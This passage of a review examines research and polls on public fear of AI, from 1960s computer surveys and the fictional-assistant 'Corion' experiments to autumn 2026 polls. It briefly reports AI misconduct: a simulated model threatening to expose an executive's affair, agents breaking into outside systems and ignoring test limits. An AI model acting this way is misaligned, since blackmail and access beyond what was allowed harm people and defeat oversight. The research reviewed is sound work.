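Pauketat and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, describing the fictional assistant Corion to 2,702 American adults in four experiments. They registered their predictions in advance, which made it harder to present a chance result as one they had predicted.

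In every version, Corion made calculations, solved problems, and found and summarised information. In Experiment 1, 129 people read seven statements describing Corion as autonomous, such as that it could turn itself on at any time. Another 125 read seven matching statements describing it as not autonomous. Each group also read a short example about a cool breeze. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when the room cooled, gave up its calculations and spent a long time reading about wind and heat. The other Corion stayed off until somebody needed a calculation.

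Everyone then read about a workday when the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime. Participants rated Corion's mind and answered questions about AI in general. Three questions measured perceived harm, such as whether AI may harm future generations. Three more measured support for bans on advanced AI.

The description raised Corion's average autonomy rating from 12 to 75 out of 100, but perceived harm from AI rose by only 0.28 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about the autonomous Corion would rate its autonomy higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 99% of the time, but would see AI as more harmful only about 58% of the time. If the description had no effect on perceived harm, the second figure would be 50%.

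Experiment 2 varied sentience in the same way. In one version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and in the other it felt nothing. In Experiments 3 and 4, people read that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The table shows the results. Those for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions of the published statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm | Effect of autonomy on support for bans | Effect of sentience on support for bans |
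|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Higher (d = 0.28) | Not tested | No reliable effect | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Higher (d = 0.32) | Not tested | Higher (d = 0.30) |
| 3 | 741 | Higher (d ≈ 0.24) | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | Lower (d ≈ 0.15) |
| 4 | 1,451 | Higher (d ≈ 0.11) | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, but the larger the experiment, the smaller the effect, and in Experiment 4 it was only just statistically significant. The average effect, weighted toward the larger experiments, is about 0.16. People find AI slightly more threatening when they read about an autonomous assistant, but most of what they feel about AI must have other causes.

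Sentience raised perceived harm only in Experiment 2, where the description did not mention whether Corion was autonomous. Participants seem to have assumed that sentience implied autonomy, since those who read about the sentient Corion rated its autonomy much higher. In Experiments 3 and 4, the description said whether Corion was autonomous, and sentience no longer made AI seem more harmful. Sentience may therefore worry people mainly because it suggests autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues found some support for this in an exploratory analysis of Experiment 4. They also note that Experiment 3 took place after ChatGPT had changed the news about AI, which could have altered people's reactions to sentient machines.

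These results count against the idea that people fear AI more when they see more of a mind in it. Sentience raised ratings of Corion's mind by about 45 points in Experiment 2, while autonomy raised them by only about 28 in Experiment 1. If the idea were right, sentience should also have had the larger and more consistent effect on perceived harm, but autonomy's effect was more consistent. Drawing on research into what people consider essential to being human, Pauketat and colleagues suggest that a machine that feels does little to threaten people's sense of being unique, because they already share pain and sensation with animals such as chickens and chimpanzees. People tend to regard self-government, however, as uniquely human.

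Reading about an autonomous Corion also made people in Experiment 1 agree more that AI deserves respect and decent treatment. This effect (d = 0.44) was larger than the effect on perceived harm. It fits Dang and Liu's view that people see the same machine as both a friend and an enemy. However, the story's mention of blame and unpaid overtime may have encouraged sympathy, and a story in which Corion ignored its boss might have had the opposite effect.

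Autonomy raised perceived harm but never raised support for bans, even though people who saw AI as more harmful were considerably more likely to support them, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that learning about one system's capacities may do little to change people's views on policy. The choice of questions may also partly explain the result. Participants were asked about such measures as a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, and someone alarmed by an office assistant that sets its own goals might not see how that ban would help.

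Pauketat and colleagues also report an average effect of 0.70 for autonomy and 0.90 for sentience across all their measures. These averages are large mainly because they include how people rated Corion's mind, autonomy and sentience, which the descriptions had more or less stated, so they are not estimates of the effect on fear.

### The same facts in humanlike words

Many people read articles that say AI "thinks" or "decides", and Hou and colleagues tested whether such words change people's views. They took published articles about large language models and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon, and edited them into two versions with the same facts. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

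Between January and May 2026, the researchers collected 900 responses from people in the United States who had no background in computer science. Each person read seven or eight pages and took a nine-question comprehension test. The researchers excluded people who got fewer than seven questions right, which left 815. Of these, 718 read one of the edited texts, and 97 read unedited excerpts about the dangers of AI.

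Participants answered questions before and after reading, including three each time about losing control of AI. One later question was whether people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another, so they can support "no effect" as well as an effect. They treated a Bayes factor below 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence.

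For loss of control, the combined results for both technologies favoured no effect of humanlike wording by a factor of 7.14. The results for recommendation systems alone also favoured no effect (4.88), but those for language models alone were inconclusive (1.94). The thirteen outcomes also covered jobs, safety testing and responsibility for harm. The combined results favoured no effect for twelve outcomes and were inconclusive for one.

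These figures depend on how large an effect the researchers assumed. In the main analysis, they assumed that if the wording mattered, it would typically shift answers by about half a point on a five-point scale. When they assumed an effect half that size, the evidence against an effect on fear of losing control became inconclusive for recommendation systems too (2.58), and the result for language models was almost exactly neutral (1.09). The experiment therefore provides good evidence against a large immediate effect of wording but little evidence about a small one.

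The topic people read about seems to have mattered more than the wording. The table shows how much agreement with the loss-of-control statements changed in each group.

| What people read | Readers | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, humanlike wording | 175 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike wording | 191 | −0.75 |
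| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | −0.69 |
| Dangers of AI | 97 | −0.14 |

Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were more extreme. For example, people were asked before reading whether AI can influence opinions, which is much easier to accept than the later statement that nobody will be able to turn it off. The groups can still be compared, because everyone answered the same questions and the groups' first answers were almost identical. Humanlike wording made a difference of 0.12 points for language models, and 0.06 points in the opposite direction for recommendation systems. The type of system made a larger difference, as agreement fell about 0.37 points less among people who read about language models than among those who read about recommendation systems.

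Hou and colleagues did not test this last difference, but a rough calculation from their published figures suggests it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The cause may simply be that one of the language-model articles was about how little anybody understands these systems, and one of the later statements was that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands.

The texts about danger clearly changed some opinions. These texts included a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Readers' ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change), and readers became less confident that testing can make AI safe (a Bayes factor of 37).

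For loss of control, however, the result was inconclusive, at 1.47 in favour of no change. The questions asked after reading were more extreme, which could have hidden an increase in worry, since this test compared the readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. Agreement fell less among these readers than in any other group, but this is weak evidence that the texts made them more worried about control, because the gap between them and the readers of the language-model articles is only about 0.2 points.

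Inie and colleagues had found no clear overall effect of humanlike wording on trust, and these results on fear are similar. An article about a model that blackmails an executive will probably alarm readers whether its author writes that the model "decided" to do it or "produced" the threat.

### Whether fear makes people see a mind

Most of these experiments vary how much of a mind an AI seems to have and then measure fear, but fear could also lead people to see a mind in AI. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that people anthropomorphize things partly to predict how those things will behave. If so, people have more reason to anthropomorphize something dangerous than something harmless, and a frightened person might be quicker to look for intentions in a machine.

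Hou and colleagues found that people used more humanlike phrases to describe a picture of a person talking to a chatbot after reading about the dangers of AI than they had before. A language model counted the phrases, and the researchers checked a sample of its work and found it accurate.

The paper's main text describes this as "strong evidence", but the Bayes factor is only 2.67, which is inconclusive by the standard in the paper's appendix. The result suggests, but does not prove, that fear leads people to see a mind in AI.

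Even a larger Bayes factor would leave other explanations open. The second picture showed a different conversation from the first and may have prompted more humanlike descriptions. Readers might also have copied the wording of the texts about danger, since the researchers had not removed humanlike language from them. One finding counts against copying. Among people who read about language models, the humanlike version did not increase the use of such phrases more than the plain version did, with strong evidence for no difference (a Bayes factor of 18). But readers may remember a story about blackmail longer than a few verbs in an explanation of neural networks. And someone who writes that a chatbot "understood" a question may not believe that it has a mind.

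A better test would separate danger from intention. Researchers could ask some people to read about an AI system that plots to shut down a power grid, and others to read about faulty software that shuts it down by accident. Both groups and a control group would then rate how much agency and experience an unrelated chatbot has. If the people who read about the accident also saw more of a mind in the chatbot than the control group did, fear itself would be the likely cause.

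If fear and anthropomorphism each increase the other, a survey correlation between them will overstate how much seeing a mind in AI causes fear. In that case, warnings about AI can also spread the humanlike picture of machines that many critics blame for the fear.

### Invented machines and single sessions

Apart from Hou and colleagues, who used articles about real technology, these researchers mostly tested reactions to machines that don't exist. Participants had to accept the description's claim that Corion set its own goals. People have to judge for themselves whether a real chatbot sets its own goals, and many may never conclude that it does. The experiments therefore measure how people react to autonomy once they believe in it, but not how often a fluent answer or a clever proof leads them to that belief.

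Pauketat and colleagues also didn't vary intelligence on its own. Corion was equally good at its job whether or not it was autonomous, so differences in competence can't explain why the autonomous version made AI seem more harmful. That fits the idea that people worry more about what a machine will do on its own initiative than about how clever it is. To test this directly, researchers would need to describe a brilliant Corion and a mediocre one, each with and without autonomy.

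The participants were not typical of the world's population either. Most were Americans who take online surveys for money, and 89% of the people in Hou and colleagues' study had already used a chatbot. People who have never used one might react more strongly, or might find the descriptions too strange to take seriously. The timing may also matter, because Hou and colleagues finished collecting answers in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Someone who has since read about AI agents that ignored the limits of a test may find it easier to imagine an assistant like Corion, and may like it less.

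Small effects can still matter when they reach many people. Suppose worry about AI follows a bell curve and 30% of adults are worried enough to say so in a poll. If everyone became more worried by 0.11 standard deviations, the effect in the largest Corion experiment, the share would rise to about 34%, which in a large country would mean millions more people.

Nobody knows whether such effects accumulate, because all of these experiments took place in a single session. People who hear for years that AI thinks and decides may become steadily more worried, or they may stop noticing the words. They also hear from friends who use AI every day without trouble. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to receive weekly articles that describe AI in either humanlike or plain terms for a year. They could measure participants' fear of losing control of AI each month during that year and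 for some months afterward.

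## What surveys say people fear, from the 1960s to 2026

Nobody has yet run a year-long experiment of that kind, but researchers have surveyed the public about thinking machines since 1963. Surveys are poor evidence of what causes fear, but better evidence of how common it is, what people are afraid of, and whether the people who believe machines think are also the people who worry.

### The "awesome thinking machine"

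In 1970 Robert S. Lee published a study of what Americans thought about computers. *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) dates his survey to 1963. Lee asked people whether they agreed with a list of statements about computers.

He then used factor analysis, as Gray and colleagues later did with ratings of minds, to find groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. For instance, if people who say the machines can think like a human being also tend to find them strange and frightening, both answers probably come from one underlying attitude. Two attitudes are independent if a person's answers in one group of statements don't help predict their answers in the other.

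Lee found two independent attitudes toward computers. One was that the computer is a beneficial tool. He called the other the "awesome thinking machine" view, which Noble and O'Connor's *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* describes as seeing the computer as "a relatively autonomous entity". Because the attitudes were independent, someone could hold both or neither.

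This is the earliest measured link between believing that machines think and feeling uneasy about them. A single survey can't show which of the two led to the other. Some people also agree more readily than others with any dramatic statement, which would link the two even if neither caused the other.

A general feeling of powerlessness could also have contributed. *A study of attitudes about computers among faculty of three community colleges* (Agnir, 1989) describes two later studies in which Coovert and Goldstein gave students Lee's statements. Students who believed they controlled the events in their own lives were more positive about computers than students who did not. Some people may therefore worry about computers because they feel they have little control over most things, whatever they think a computer is.

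### Canada in 1971

In June 1971 the Social Survey Research Centre, a Toronto polling firm, surveyed 1,030 people across Canada for the federal government. Its report, *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), gives the share who agreed with each statement in the survey.

| Statement about computers | Agreed |
|---|---|
| They will cause unemployment | about 70% |
| They make you feel people are just becoming numbers | 62% |
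| They will make people think less | 55% |
| There is almost no limit to what they can do | 53% |
| People are going too far in using them | 43% |
| They can make some important decisions better than people | 35% |
| They will take over our personal lives | 28% |
| They can think the way humans can | 14% |

Twice as many people expected computers to take over their personal lives as thought computers could think like humans. So at least half of the people who feared a takeover did not believe computers could think like humans, and must have been worried about something else.

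The researchers also ran a factor analysis on 27 of their questions, which produced seven groups of answers. The largest, which they named "Depersonalization/Loss of Control", contained the fears. People who thought computers would take over their lives also tended to expect unemployment, threats to family life and a more complicated world. The statement that computers think like humans belonged, rather weakly, to a separate group about the computer as a "supermachine", which also included statements about its accuracy and good decisions. Judgements of computers' intelligence formed another group.

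Lee's results grouped the idea that computers think with unease about them, but the Canadian results separated the two. The difference may be partly technical, because an analysis that sorts answers into two groups has to combine answers that one with seven groups can separate. The Canadian researchers also warned that their seven groups explained only 53% of the variation in people's answers, which they blamed on sampling error and public confusion about computers.

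To find out who held each attitude, the researchers repeatedly split the Canadian sample into the subgroups whose answers differed most. The people most afraid of losing control were outside the mainstream of employment, expected computers to change children's lives greatly, and worried about leaks of personal information. The people most positive about technology's benefits were also outside the mainstream of employment, but they had never experienced a computer error and saw the computer either as an intelligent machine or as just another appliance.

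### Australia in the 1980s

P. R. Morrison gave Lee's statements to students at the University of New England in Australia and published the results in 1983. In Lee's study, the view of computers as beneficial tools explained the most variation in people's answers. Noble and O'Connor report that the most important factor among Morrison's students combined worries about lost jobs and dehumanisation with fears about computers' reliability and their "power over the lives of individuals". Morrison suggested that attitudes might have become more negative since Lee's study.

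This finding shows that fear of computers' power had become an important difference between people, but not that most people felt it. A factor explains a lot of variation when people disagree about it, so if every student had thought computers useful, usefulness would have explained none of the variation. Morrison also compared Australian students with the American public, so some of the apparent change over time may be a difference between countries or age groups.

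Noble and O'Connor surveyed users of the same university's library in April 1984, a month after it had introduced a computer catalogue. Users answered on the catalogue's own terminals and gave 271 usable sets of answers. In their responses to fifteen statements about technology in general, the main factor this time was distrust, which included the statement that computers have their own minds, "which the user is powerless to alter". Yet 95.6% accepted the new catalogue. Evidently they could distrust computers in general and still be content with this one, although the most distrustful expected to use it less.

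### From computers to AI

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has tracked American opinion since 2021 through its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. About 3,500 people took part in the 2021 and 2023 rounds. In 2023, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI.

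The survey shows that many people object to both kinds of machine, but not that they do so out of fear. Some might want to ban sentient AI to protect it, and 38% supported legal rights for it. The experiments with Corion also found no consistent effect of sentience on support for bans, so the survey answers may not mean that people find feelings in a machine at least as alarming as intelligence.

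Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults from 9 to 15 June 2025 and found that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Only 10% were more excited than concerned. The survey also found that 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high, while 25% rated the benefits as high.

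The survey also asked how AI would affect people's ability to think creatively, but not whether AI itself is creative. Of those surveyed, 53% thought AI would worsen this ability and 16% thought AI would improve it. People might expect it to worsen for opposite reasons. One might think AI writes so well that nobody will bother to learn how, and another might think AI's writing is dull and will make everyone else's dull too. Both concerns are about people losing an ability rather than losing control of AI.

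Respondents were less pessimistic about AI's effect on people's ability to solve problems, which 38% expected AI to worsen and 29% expected it to improve. Only 5% expected AI to improve people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 50% expected AI to harm it.

Younger people now seem more pessimistic than older people, a reversal of the pattern in the 1980s. Reese and colleagues interviewed 1,076 Texans by telephone in 1984 about new communication technologies, and older people gave more pessimistic answers to all five questions. In a survey published by Creative Computing (1976), 80% of adults but only 57% of young people thought computers were best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks. In Pew's survey, however, 61% of adults under 30 thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with about four in ten people 65 and over. The younger group had also heard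 much more about AI and used it more often. The surveys covered different technologies, but Pew's results give little support to the idea that familiarity reassures people.

Concern varies widely between countries. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 50% in the United States and Italy, 34% in the median country, and 16% in South Korea. Americans therefore don't represent the world well, although researchers study them most. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28.3% covered the United States and 9.6% covered Germany, the second most studied country.

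Biały and colleagues also found that almost none of the studies that collected data covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. So until early 2025, researchers had seldom asked the public about the kind of system experts mean when they talk about losing control.

### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, several polling organisations asked Americans directly about an AI disaster. AI companies had by then disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, and industry leaders had called for a slowdown.

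CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Of the polls, this one comes closest to measuring the fear of losing control, because it specifies harm that nobody told the AI to do. The poll also found optimism about AI's contribution to science and a preference for slowing AI's development rather than stopping it.

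*Politico* surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the same month. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The headline overstates the poll, which measured how likely people thought a disaster was, not how frightened they were. People who see a moderate chance of catastrophe may seldom think about it.

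Other polls followed quickly. Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, and the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) described a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research on 8 October. The table shows what each poll asked about.

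| Source | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worry about it |
| Landymore, on the *Politico* poll | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds say at least "moderate" |
| Lange | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
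| Associated Press | The speed of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Associated Press | Whether the government should ensure that AI stays under human control | About 8 in 10 call this extremely or very important |

Worry was common among supporters of both main parties. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw AI as at least a moderate risk to humanity. The partisan gap was wider in the AP-NORC poll, where about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

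Only 26% of *Politico*'s respondents thought that AI leaders' warnings about the danger were a marketing stunt. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. The two findings are compatible, because people can distrust a company and still believe it when it admits that its product is dangerous.

It is harder to say how much the events of the summer changed people's minds. Lange reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier. That was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, but chance could easily produce a three-point rise in polls of the usual size. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March. Neither question mentions control, so people who read about the break-ins may have become more worried about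 the distant future without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse.

### What the question does to the answer

Surveys get different results when they name a danger than when they let people name their own. Pew asked Americans who rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words, and they most often said that AI weakens human skills and connections, rather than that machines could escape control. But when CBS News asked about machines that act on their own to harm people, most respondents were worried.

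Some of this difference may be due to the fifteen months between the surveys, during which AI agents became more capable and a number of them misbehaved. The form of the question probably matters too. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, while a closed question has them judge something they may never have thought about. A homeowner asked to name her worries may mention only the mortgage, but she will sincerely say yes if asked whether a fire would concern her.

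The same person can give both kinds of answer. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator* as something that "people relate to", and said he did not know where AI would end up. A pollster who asked him for one worry would record jobs, but one who asked about killer robots might well record that worry too.

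Small differences in wording also matter. Quinnipiac asked about future systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, which allows for a very remote possibility. Almost half of the 73% who were concerned were only somewhat concerned. In its question about human control, AP-NORC asked what was important, not what was likely. People who think AI will never escape control can still want the government to make sure it doesn't.

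The answers that pollsters offer also affect the results. In the *Politico* poll, 48% agreed that AI had become so advanced that its development should pause. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Apparently, many people accept a pause when the main alternative is carrying on, but prefer a milder option when pollsters offer one.

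About six in ten of Pew's respondents wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. They might have been thinking of a bank that uses software to refuse loans, or a phone that adds AI features without their consent. This is a complaint about companies and other users of AI, and people who make it may not fear that the software will act against its owner's instructions.

People can also express stronger views about computers when a question concerns effects further from their own lives. In the Canadian survey, only 11% expected computers to change their own lives greatly or entirely, but 36% expected this for society and 50% for the lives of children. In the 1980s, Norris and Lumsden asked 450 American schoolteachers about computers. Agnir reports that the teachers were very positive about educational computing in general, but less keen to have computers in their own classrooms.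 A question about humanity's survival may likewise bring out stronger opinions than one about the respondent's own future.

To address this problem, Agnir asked about each subject in three ways when he surveyed 159 college teachers in December 1984. The statements on control were that "we humans no longer completely control computers", that humans will always control them, and "I do not feel that computers are out of control". A teacher whose bank kept sending her the wrong bill might agree with the first and still be sure of the second. A poll that used only one of these statements could find widespread alarm or widespread calm among the same people, depending on which one it used.

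### People or machines

When Quinnipiac asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion.

This result means that the 73% who were concerned about human survival can't be read as the share of Americans who fear losing control of AI. That group would include people who picture a terrorist designing a virus with a chatbot's help, or a government with AI weapons, and neither of these is a fear that AI will escape control. The 33% isn't that share either, because people had to choose the danger that concerned them more, and many may have feared both.

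The library users of 1984 seem to have had similar priorities. Noble and O'Connor report average scores for each statement, with lower scores apparently meaning more agreement. The statement that computers can serve evil purposes "if they fall into the wrong hands" scored 3.1, and the statement that computers have their own minds scored 5.7. It was easy to justify agreeing more with the first statement in 1984, because no computer appeared to act on its own initiative. By September 2026 people had read about agents that broke into other companies' systems without being told to, but more of them still worried about the human user than about the AI itself.

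Their answer is reasonable, because fraudsters had been using AI for years, whereas the companies had stopped their stray agents within weeks. But the distinction between people and machines is not as clear as it was in the question. When a careless company gives an agent too much access, the case involves both an autonomous machine and a human failing, and respondents had to decide for themselves how to classify it.

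### Whether the same people see a mind and feel afraid

To learn whether the people who think AI is intelligent are also the people who fear it, researchers have to ask each person about both and calculate the correlation. A national poll can show that many people hold each view without showing that the same people hold both.

The library survey makes a rough estimate possible. Noble and O'Connor published each statement's loadings, which are its correlations with the two factors they found, distrust and positive acceptance. Four statements are especially relevant:

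| Statement | Loading on distrust | Loading on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Computers have their own minds, which users can't alter | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Individuals will no longer count for much | 0.61 | −0.34 |
| Computers can make important decisions better than people | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| There is no limit to what computers can do | 0.32 | 0.48 |

People who thought that computers had minds of their own tended to distrust them, but were hardly more or less likely to accept them. The belief that computers made superior decisions was linked equally to distrust and acceptance, and the belief that they had unlimited powers was linked somewhat more to acceptance. Dang and Liu later found similarly mixed feelings towards robots with high mental abilities.

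Because the two factors were uncorrelated, multiplying a pair of statements' loadings on each factor and adding the results gives the approximate correlation between the statements. The fear that individuals will no longer count is the nearest thing in the questionnaire to a fear of domination. For this fear and the belief that computers have their own minds, the estimate is:

0.61 × 0.61 + 0.06 × (−0.34) ≈ 0.35

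For the same fear and the belief that computers make better decisions, it is:

0.33 × 0.61 + 0.32 × (−0.34) ≈ 0.09

If answers follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.35 means that someone who believes more strongly than average that computers have minds has about a 61% chance of being more afraid than average, compared with 50% if there were no connection. For someone who believes more strongly than average that computers make better decisions, the chance is about 53%. Fear was therefore moderately related to seeing a will in the machine and hardly related to seeing ability in it.

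These figures are rough, because the two factors together explained only 32% of the variation in answers. The statement about minds also includes the claim that the user is powerless, so some of its connection with fear comes from its wording. The respondents were users of a university library in a small Australian city, judging a machine that looked up books.

In Malecki and colleagues' experiment with AI art, the correlation between perceived agency and identity threat was about half the higher of these estimates. No large national survey appears to have published a correlation between how intelligent or creative people think AI is and how much they fear losing control of it. Respondents to the AIMS survey answer questions about both AI's mental capacities and the harm it may do, so researchers could calculate a similar correlation from its data.

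Until then, the best anyone can do is compare totals from different surveys, as with the Canadian figures. In 2023, one in five Americans believed that some AI was already sentient, and in 2026, nearly three in four were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Unless belief in sentient AI has almost doubled since 2023, at least half of those concerned do not think any AI is sentient.

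## Effects on trust, blame, policy and AI itself

People's views of AI affect whether they follow its advice, whom they blame when it goes wrong and which laws they ask for. People also write about AI, and developers train new models on what they write.

### Trust

People over-rely on an AI system when they accept its answers more readily than its accuracy warrants. It makes sense to trust a system that is usually right, so trust alone isn't over-reliance. To detect it, researchers need to know which answers are wrong and count how often people accept them.

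Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and its users accept 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. If giving the assistant a human name and voice led users to accept 75 right answers and 18 wrong ones, they would trust it more, but 8 of the 13 extra answers they accepted would be wrong.

Many experiments on humanlike AI measure trust without checking whether it is misplaced. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment of this kind, in which people using a driving simulator trusted a self-driving car more when it had a human name and voice. The simulated crash was unavoidable, so the experiment couldn't show whether the extra trust was a mistake.

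Chatbots usually display text a few words at a time, as if somebody were typing. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) tested whether the way text appears affects how people see the tool. They asked 297 people to imagine writing with AI tools that displayed text at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, backwards, or in random order. The two slower speeds made the tool seem more human, and people rated the text highest at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most people read. They trusted the tool less when text appeared backwards or in random order, perhaps only because it was annoying to read. The display style didn't measurably change their willingness to adopt the tool, and the experiment didn't test whether they would accept false statements.

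Descriptions of an AI system seem to affect trust less than the experience of using it. Inie and colleagues found that humanlike descriptions had no overall effect on trust. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which calling a car's AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" also made no overall difference.

Two experiments bear more closely on over-reliance, and together they suggest that whether a humanlike style leads to it depends on how the system uses that style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to sound warmer and more empathetic, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. A user who trusted a model more for its warmth would therefore be trusting a less accurate one. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a humanlike phrase such as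 "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes.

### Blame

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a blurry portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. An AI program had generated the image, and the Parisian art collective Obvious had selected, printed and marketed it. Obvious had apparently made small changes to code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, who received none of the money. In its publicity, the collective said that an artificial intelligence had "managed to create art".

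Epstein and colleagues used this case to study how people assign credit and blame. About 130 people read a story about an AI-made artwork that either sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for breaking copyright law. People who rated the AI above the median for humanlikeness gave it more responsibility than the others did (an average score of 4.75, against 3.03). The link was stronger when the artwork led to a fine (a correlation of 0.50) than when it sold well (0.21).

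In a second experiment, about 320 participants read a description of the AI either as a tool that an artist used or as an artist that acted for itself. They rated how responsible the AI and several people were, and divided $400,000 in awards or fines among those people. The effect sizes in the table are rough conversions of the published statistics.

| Who | Change in responsibility when the AI was an agent | Change in share of the money |
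|---|---|---|
| The AI | Higher (d ≈ 0.3) | Not eligible |
| The artist who used it | Lower (d ≈ 0.4) | Lower (d ≈ 0.6) |
| The technologist who developed it | Higher (d ≈ 0.35) | Higher (d ≈ 0.5) |

Participants assigned less responsibility to the artist, as critics of humanlike language would expect, but more to the technologist, as if they thought that whoever makes an agent is responsible for what it does. In both versions, they still held the artist more accountable than any other person. The result for the AI itself is the least certain of the three, because the test statistic indicates weaker evidence than the published significance level does.

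The two descriptions differed in substance as well as style. The tool did what the artist wanted, while the AI artist acted independently, and it is reasonable to hold something more responsible for what it does independently. Hou and colleagues varied only the wording. They asked people to rank a user, a developer and an AI system by their responsibility for harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. When they combined their results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of humanlike wording on the responsibility of any of the three. For language models alone, the evidence for no effect was clear only for the developer. People's view of what a machine did seems to affect blame more than the wording used to describe it.

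People may also judge the user of an AI tool differently depending on whether the result is good or bad. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave users more credit for good work when the AI had learned from the users' own earlier writing. This training didn't significantly change how much participants blamed users for harmful work, with a partial exception in China. For harmful content, British participants blamed people who had used any AI more than people who had used none.

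### The charge that fear of runaway AI is a distraction

Others besides Bender and Hanna object that talk of runaway AI distracts people from present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance and fake pornography. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this case. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes its statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Existential risks are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes a similar warning from the UK House of Lords, although a committee there accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out. The paper adds that a focus on existential risk reflects the priorities of wealthy countries, and cites misinformation in Kenya as a harm already under way.

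The charge rests on the assumption that attention is scarce, so that someone who worries more about extinction will worry less about a biased hiring program. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

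Stories about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gives the critics some support, though the result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, this rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even after reading the frightening headlines, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

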